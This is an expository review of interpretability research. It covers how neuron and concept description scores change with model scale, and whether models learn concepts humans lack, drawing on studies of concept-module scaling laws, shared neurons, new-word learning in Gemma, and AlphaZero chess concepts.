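All four measures improved with compute in both types of model. Compute alone explained 49 to 75 per cent of the variance, and treating parameters and tokens separately raised this to 62 to 94 per cent. The researchers then used the laws to predict results for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked tokens.

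| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The laws predict three of the measures fairly well. Guide Labs' own summary, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), says the result for concept independence loss was better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from compute. The law based on parameters and tokens fitted this measure better in the small models, explaining 94 per cent of the variance compared with 75 per cent for the compute law, but the larger model's actual loss was about two and a half times what it predicted.

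### Trained measures and ordinary neuron scores

Guide Labs' results are compatible with OpenAI's because Guide Labs trains its models directly for most of what it measures, whereas GPT-2 XL was not trained to have neurons that GPT-4 could describe. Guide Labs' training penalises errors in detecting the listed concepts and any linear relationship between *n* and *u*. It also pushes *r* towards zero, which tends to raise concept contribution. Larger models can be expected to do better on these targets, much as they do at predicting text.

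Unlike the other measures, known concept alignment is not directly rewarded in training. It is also the closest to a description score, because it compares a concept's name with its effect. Madsen and colleagues found that alignment improved mainly with more training tokens. In the models that predict the next token, the number of parameters made almost no difference. The evidence that size itself helps therefore comes mostly from concept loss and concept independence loss, which training optimises.

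The fixed list also removes the main reason to expect more mixing in large models, which is that they learn more concepts. Every model has to represent the same 33,000 concepts, and a wider model has more room for them. Guide Labs suggests this as a possible explanation for the effect of size. Any further concepts that a larger model learns go into *u*, unnamed. Concept contribution counts both *n* and *u*, so Steerling-8B's 0.876 includes the contribution of unnamed concepts as well as named ones.

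The improvement with scale may also look larger than it is because the concept module takes up so much of the smallest models. It makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters at the 10-million scale but only about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the smallest models worse at predicting text, so prediction improves more steeply with scale. The module's larger share in small models could have a similar effect on the interpretability measures.

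None of the four measures covers the ordinary neurons in the layers before the concept module. Those neurons could become more mixed as the models grow, even while the module's results improve. Scoring descriptions of them in models trained with and without the module would show whether training with it changes the rest of the model.

### Shared and unshared neurons in models up to 30 billion parameters

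In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether mixing grows in ordinary language models. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which are neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through two models of similar size and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each correlated most strongly with the other.

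The study compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families, with between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons has 50 times as many neurons as a model with 40,000, but only about 10 times as many shared neurons, so the shared fraction is about a fifth as large. Untrained models had few matches and no consistent trend, so the matching method alone does not produce the growth.

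As models grew, shared neurons also became more selective and more often had a single meaning. The growing group of other neurons stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited number of neurons, in which the most useful concepts have largely dedicated neurons and each model mixes the rest differently.

This could lower the average description score even as the best neurons become clearer. In a hypothetical example, shared neurons score 0.60 and all others score 0.10. If 20 per cent of a small model's neurons are shared, its average is 0.20. If only 4 per cent are shared in a larger model, its average is 0.12, even though neither group has become harder to describe. Such a change would fit the two peaks that Choi and colleagues found in some Llama layers.

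But an unshared neuron is not necessarily mixed, because it could represent a single concept that the other model stores differently. The study also did not score descriptions of the neurons. Its explanation assumes that models of every size have more features than neurons, so its fit to the data does not establish that mixing grows. The results are clearer evidence that the proportion of less selective neurons grows than that each of these neurons represents more concepts.

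There is strong evidence that mixing concepts lowers neuron scores at a fixed model size. In GPT-2 XL, the same explainer did much better with directions than with neurons. A model trained to have sparse neurons also scored well above dense models of equal width or equal loss. There is much less evidence that mixing causes the decline with size. Researchers could test this by scoring both neurons and dictionary features across the Pythia models. If the features scored the same at every size while the neurons' scores halved from the smallest model to the largest, the square-root rule would imply that each neuron in the largest model represents about four times as many concepts as one in the smallest.

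## Arguments and evidence about concepts humans lack

OpenAI's suggestion that some neurons represent concepts people "don't understand or have words for" combines two problems. People can often learn a concept they have no word for, but no explanation, however good, would teach them a concept they can't understand.

### Three kinds of low-scoring concept

A unit in a language model could respond to a concept that has no name but is easy to learn, in the way that a few examples would have been enough to teach someone the idea of "doomscrolling" (compulsively reading bad news online) before anyone coined the word.

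Another unit might follow a pattern too intricate for a short description, like a tax rule with 40 exceptions. People could understand every exception, but a one-line description would have to leave out most of them.

A unit could also respond to a concept that people couldn't grasp even with unlimited examples, perhaps because it combines thousands of weak statistical cues that nobody can keep in mind together. It is hard to distinguish such a concept from one that is only intricate, because someone who can't work out a pattern in an hour might learn it in a year.

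A low score can't tell these cases apart. Suppose that a unit is either on or off, and that both the unit and the scorer's predictions are rarely on. The simulation score is then approximately

√(precision × recall)

A description that is too broad lowers precision, and one that is too narrow lowers recall. The numbers below are invented.

| What the unit responds to | What the description says | Precision | Recall | Score |
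|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teachable concept with no name | The nearest common word, which is too broad | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| An intricate pattern | A quarter of the conditions | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A concept beyond human grasp | A familiar topic that often accompanies it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A neuron that mixes four ordinary concepts also scores about 0.50 if its description names one of them. Reporting precision and recall separately wouldn't reliably tell these units apart, because an explainer could use a word that is too broad or too narrow for any of them.

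A high average score doesn't rule out such concepts either. If 95 per cent of features have a detection score of 0.85 and the other 5 per cent score at chance, the average is still 0.83. A feature that represents a concept with no name can also score well. If it responds to an unnamed subset of legal writing, the description "legal text" will pass a detection test whose counterexamples are random web pages. Some concepts may also be in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which feature scores don't cover.

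### A conjectured dip in interpretability

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, offered a conjecture about how concepts change with capability. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes a graph Olah used to show how easy models might be to understand as they become more capable.

The curve starts high because people can easily read the coefficients of a very simple model, such as a linear regression. Olah explains that it then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise, and the curve rises until models reach roughly human-level performance. It then falls again as models develop concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien to people.

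Hubinger doubts that the final fall in interpretability is inevitable. He attributes the fall to the assumption that a person interprets the model without help, and thinks interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off, if the overseer had help from AI.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah called it a fairly accurate account of his views. Someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program much stronger than any human player, would be on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but he hoped that people could understand its concepts with effort. He expected the final decline to come from concepts that are very useful once learned but take more and more work to learn. If so, many alien concepts would be teachable, at least at first.

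Daniel Filan reviewed the post a year later and found the evidence weak. He wrote that image classifiers seem to use nearly human concepts, but that researchers didn't know how the networks constructed them. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from a network. Neuroscientists, for example, can't read ordinary human concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A low description score could therefore mean that the method failed to extract a familiar concept.

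The forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* later questioned whether the dip exists in language models. Its author had assumed that GPT-2 was near the bottom. For example, a model of that size might not fully connect "cheese" with the French "fromage", while a larger one could represent both words as one concept. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that tiny language models are fairly easy to interpret and larger ones are harder, whereas tiny image models are very hard.

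Olah warned against taking the graph too seriously. He drew it for a talk in about 2017 to show a vague intuition based on informal observations of image models. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. AlexNet, a much larger network trained on photographs, has quite a few recognisable neurons, and InceptionV1 seemed even clearer.

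Olah's last example, InceptionV1, is also called GoogLeNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested interpretability with people, none of the newer image models surpassed this older network. That result does not support a continued rise in interpretability beyond Olah's last example.

Olah offered several other explanations for the pattern. Smaller models may memorise peculiar details of their training data, later models may have less superposition, or the trend may be specific to image models. He suspected a mixture of causes but thought superposition was the main one in language models. Although he is the most prominent source of the alien-concepts conjecture, his view implies that a fall in neuron scores would come mainly from neurons mixing several concepts.

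Under the original curve, alien concepts wouldn't explain OpenAI's result either. The models in the GPT-2 range were far below human performance at most tasks, so a fall there would belong to the first decline, where concepts are confused. This reading is uncertain because capability isn't a single quantity, and GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects, according to the forum post. The upper end of the conjecture is also hard to test with existing scores, because Gemma 2 27B, the largest subject model in the dictionary comparisons, is much less capable than the strongest models of 2026.

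### Teaching a model new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words to understand AI. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts, which makes interpretability a problem of communication. They say a good new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey precise information. As a demonstration, they trained one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

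*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, argues that familiar concepts should explain less of models' behaviour as the models improve, because they derive their concepts from trillions of words of text, from further training on feedback and from quirks of their design. This makes it plausible that models will learn more complex concepts, but people may already know a complex concept or be able to learn it.

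Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding. Each of the 2,100 training examples contained a question, a request such as "Give me a ~ answer" (where "~" stands for the new word), and a response that showed the intended concept. Training made these responses more likely than the model's usual ones.

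The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. They collected synonyms and also put twelve open-ended questions to the model, whose answers Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed into one long description. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured its effect on Gemma's answers:

share of gap closed = (*x* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

Here *b* is the model's usual score, *t* is the score of the training examples, and *x* is the score with the new word or its description. For example, Gemma's usual responses averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A word that closes 98 per cent of this gap brings the average down to about 2 sentences. Values above 100 per cent mean the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

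| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did much better than single words, so a concept that no single word captures may still have a workable description. But an effective description needn't identify the intended concept. The description for wrong answers is an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters and to sound confused or unhelpful. Such answers are wrong, but a reader might not realise from the instruction that the training concept was simply incorrectness.

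Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that have an effect people wouldn't predict. In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, Gemma generated the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences, closing about 65 per cent of the gap to a single sentence. It also reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4.

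If the explainer and scorer share an association that people lack, a description could score well and still mislead a human reader. The average score might then stay high even as the concepts become less familiar to people. Hewitt and colleagues' experiments suggest this risk, but they tested control of a model's answers rather than prediction of activations, so it is unclear how often this problem affects description scores.

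The seven concepts in the table already had names, so they are poor examples of concepts that people lack. A harder case was "likely", meaning that Gemini would assign the response a higher average probability than a reference response. People can understand this definition, but would probably struggle to recognise such responses. A trained word produced a likely response 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for prompts containing five examples.

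However, much of this success may come from brevity. The researchers trained a word for short answers together with "likely", and it produced likely responses 72 per cent of the time, more often than the "likely" word itself. When they asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, only 4 per cent were short, and the success rate for "likely" fell to 24 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when they asked only for numbers. The new word therefore seems to capture something besides brevity, but its separate effect is much smaller than the headline result suggests.

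In all these experiments, the researchers chose the concept and the model learned a word for it. The results show that new words can make communication with a model easier. To support the premise that models already have concepts people lack, researchers would have to begin with something they found inside a model.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts humans lack in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person. Chess suits this search because centuries of play have left a good record of what people know.

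AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separated them. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations in the better and worse lines, the method finds

the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step compared. Keeping ‖*v*‖₁ small leaves most entries of *v* at zero, which favours a simple concept. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.

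An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes how the researchers filtered the candidate concepts. They first tested whether training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept helped it find AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

Next, they tested each concept for novelty by reconstructing its direction separately from the network's activations on human games and on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was more accurate, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests.

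Four leading grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests were short. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by one puzzle. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. This is a rise of 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points if the puzzles are independent.

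The study also had no control group that attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The players may have improved because the second set was easier or because they had learned AlphaZero's general style. The weaker network improved more on positions from the concept it was trained on than on random ones, so the network, at least, learned something specific.

The concepts were hard to put into words. In one position, most players would continue attacking the king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as dynamic manoeuvres across the board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it. It would probably be hard to predict when the concept applies from such a short description, although it may be learnable from examples.

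It is less clear that the concepts were entirely new. One involved provoking a pawn move with a bishop before retreating, a familiar idea that AlphaZero combined with an unusual queen sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four moves beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often differs from people in when it applies chess ideas and how much weight it gives them. They also count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge.

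One concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces above recovering lost material, did not seem to transfer. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before training but not in another afterwards. Two puzzles are too few to show that humans can't grasp the concept. The study also can't show how many such concepts AlphaZero has, because the researchers selected concepts that they could teach to another network.

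In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though it was trained without human games. A system can therefore become superhuman and still represent many concepts that people recognise. Research on AlphaZero is also the best evidence that a model can contain teachable concepts that experts lack, but it covers one program and doesn't compare model sizes.

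### Familiar concepts in models of different sizes

If language models replaced human concepts with alien ones as they grew, larger models should treat everyday concepts less like humans do. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.

For each concept, such as "cat", they tested how well every neuron distinguished 400 sentences containing it from 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They called a neuron an expert on the concept if its average precision, a measure of this ability, was above a threshold. They defined the similarity of two concepts as the number of neurons that were experts on both, divided by the number that were experts on either. If "cat" had 100 experts, "dog" had 80 and 60 neurons were experts on both, the similarity would be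 60 / 120, or 0.5.

The researchers compared these values with human similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. The table gives rank correlations at a threshold of 0.5.

| Source of similarity values | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Pythia 70M neurons | 0.70 |
| Pythia 1B neurons | 0.77 |
| Pythia 12B neurons | 0.79 |
| Other people | 0.84 |

The match improves slightly from the smallest model to the 1B model and then barely changes. The neurons also reflect familiar categories. In the 12B model, 42 per cent of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" are also expert neurons for "animal", compared with 8 per cent or less when the researchers shuffled the categories.

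These results are evidence against the idea that larger models lose human concepts, at least up to 12 billion parameters. They provide little evidence about whether larger models add unfamiliar ones, because every concept in the test already had a word. For example, if a small model had 1,000 familiar concepts and a larger one had the same 1,000 plus 500 that nobody has named, both could match the human ratings perfectly.

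The task may also be too easy to separate the models, as Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge. They note that the relationships between concepts start to appear about 4,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run. As with probes, an expert neuron for "cat" could also respond to unrelated things and have a low description score.

### Findings that would support the hypothesis

To test whether concepts that people lack explain falling scores, researchers would need to rule out simpler causes. They could split each low-scoring unit with a larger dictionary. If the parts have good descriptions, the original unit was a mixture. They could then give the remaining units to several strong explainers and to human experts with plenty of time and context.

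A small classifier should still be able to predict the activations of the units that remain. If it can't, the units may be noisy or depend on information outside the excerpts. A randomised control would show whether such units appear without learning.

Researchers could then try to teach people the pattern from examples, as in the chess study. Participants would judge texts and receive feedback, then take a test on texts they hadn't seen. A control group would practise on an unrelated unit before taking the same test.

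| Can people learn it from examples? | Does a page-long description work? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | A teachable concept, with no name if no existing word fits |
| No | Yes | A pattern too intricate for a short description |
| No | No | Possibly a concept beyond human grasp |

Successfully teaching people a concept would be much stronger evidence than failing to, because people who fail might learn it with better examples or more practice. Researchers could at least make it more plausible that people can't grasp a concept by showing that experts fail to recognize it after long training while the classifier succeeds, and that changing the unit has a consistent effect on the model's output.

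Units for concepts people lack would also have to become much more common in larger models to explain the fall in scores. Suppose that ordinary units score 0.30 and units for concepts people lack score 0. A small model with only ordinary units would average 0.30. For a larger model's average to fall to 0.20 for this reason alone, a third of its units would have to represent concepts people lack. A random sample of 100 units from each model would be enough to detect a change that large, but detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take about 430 from each.
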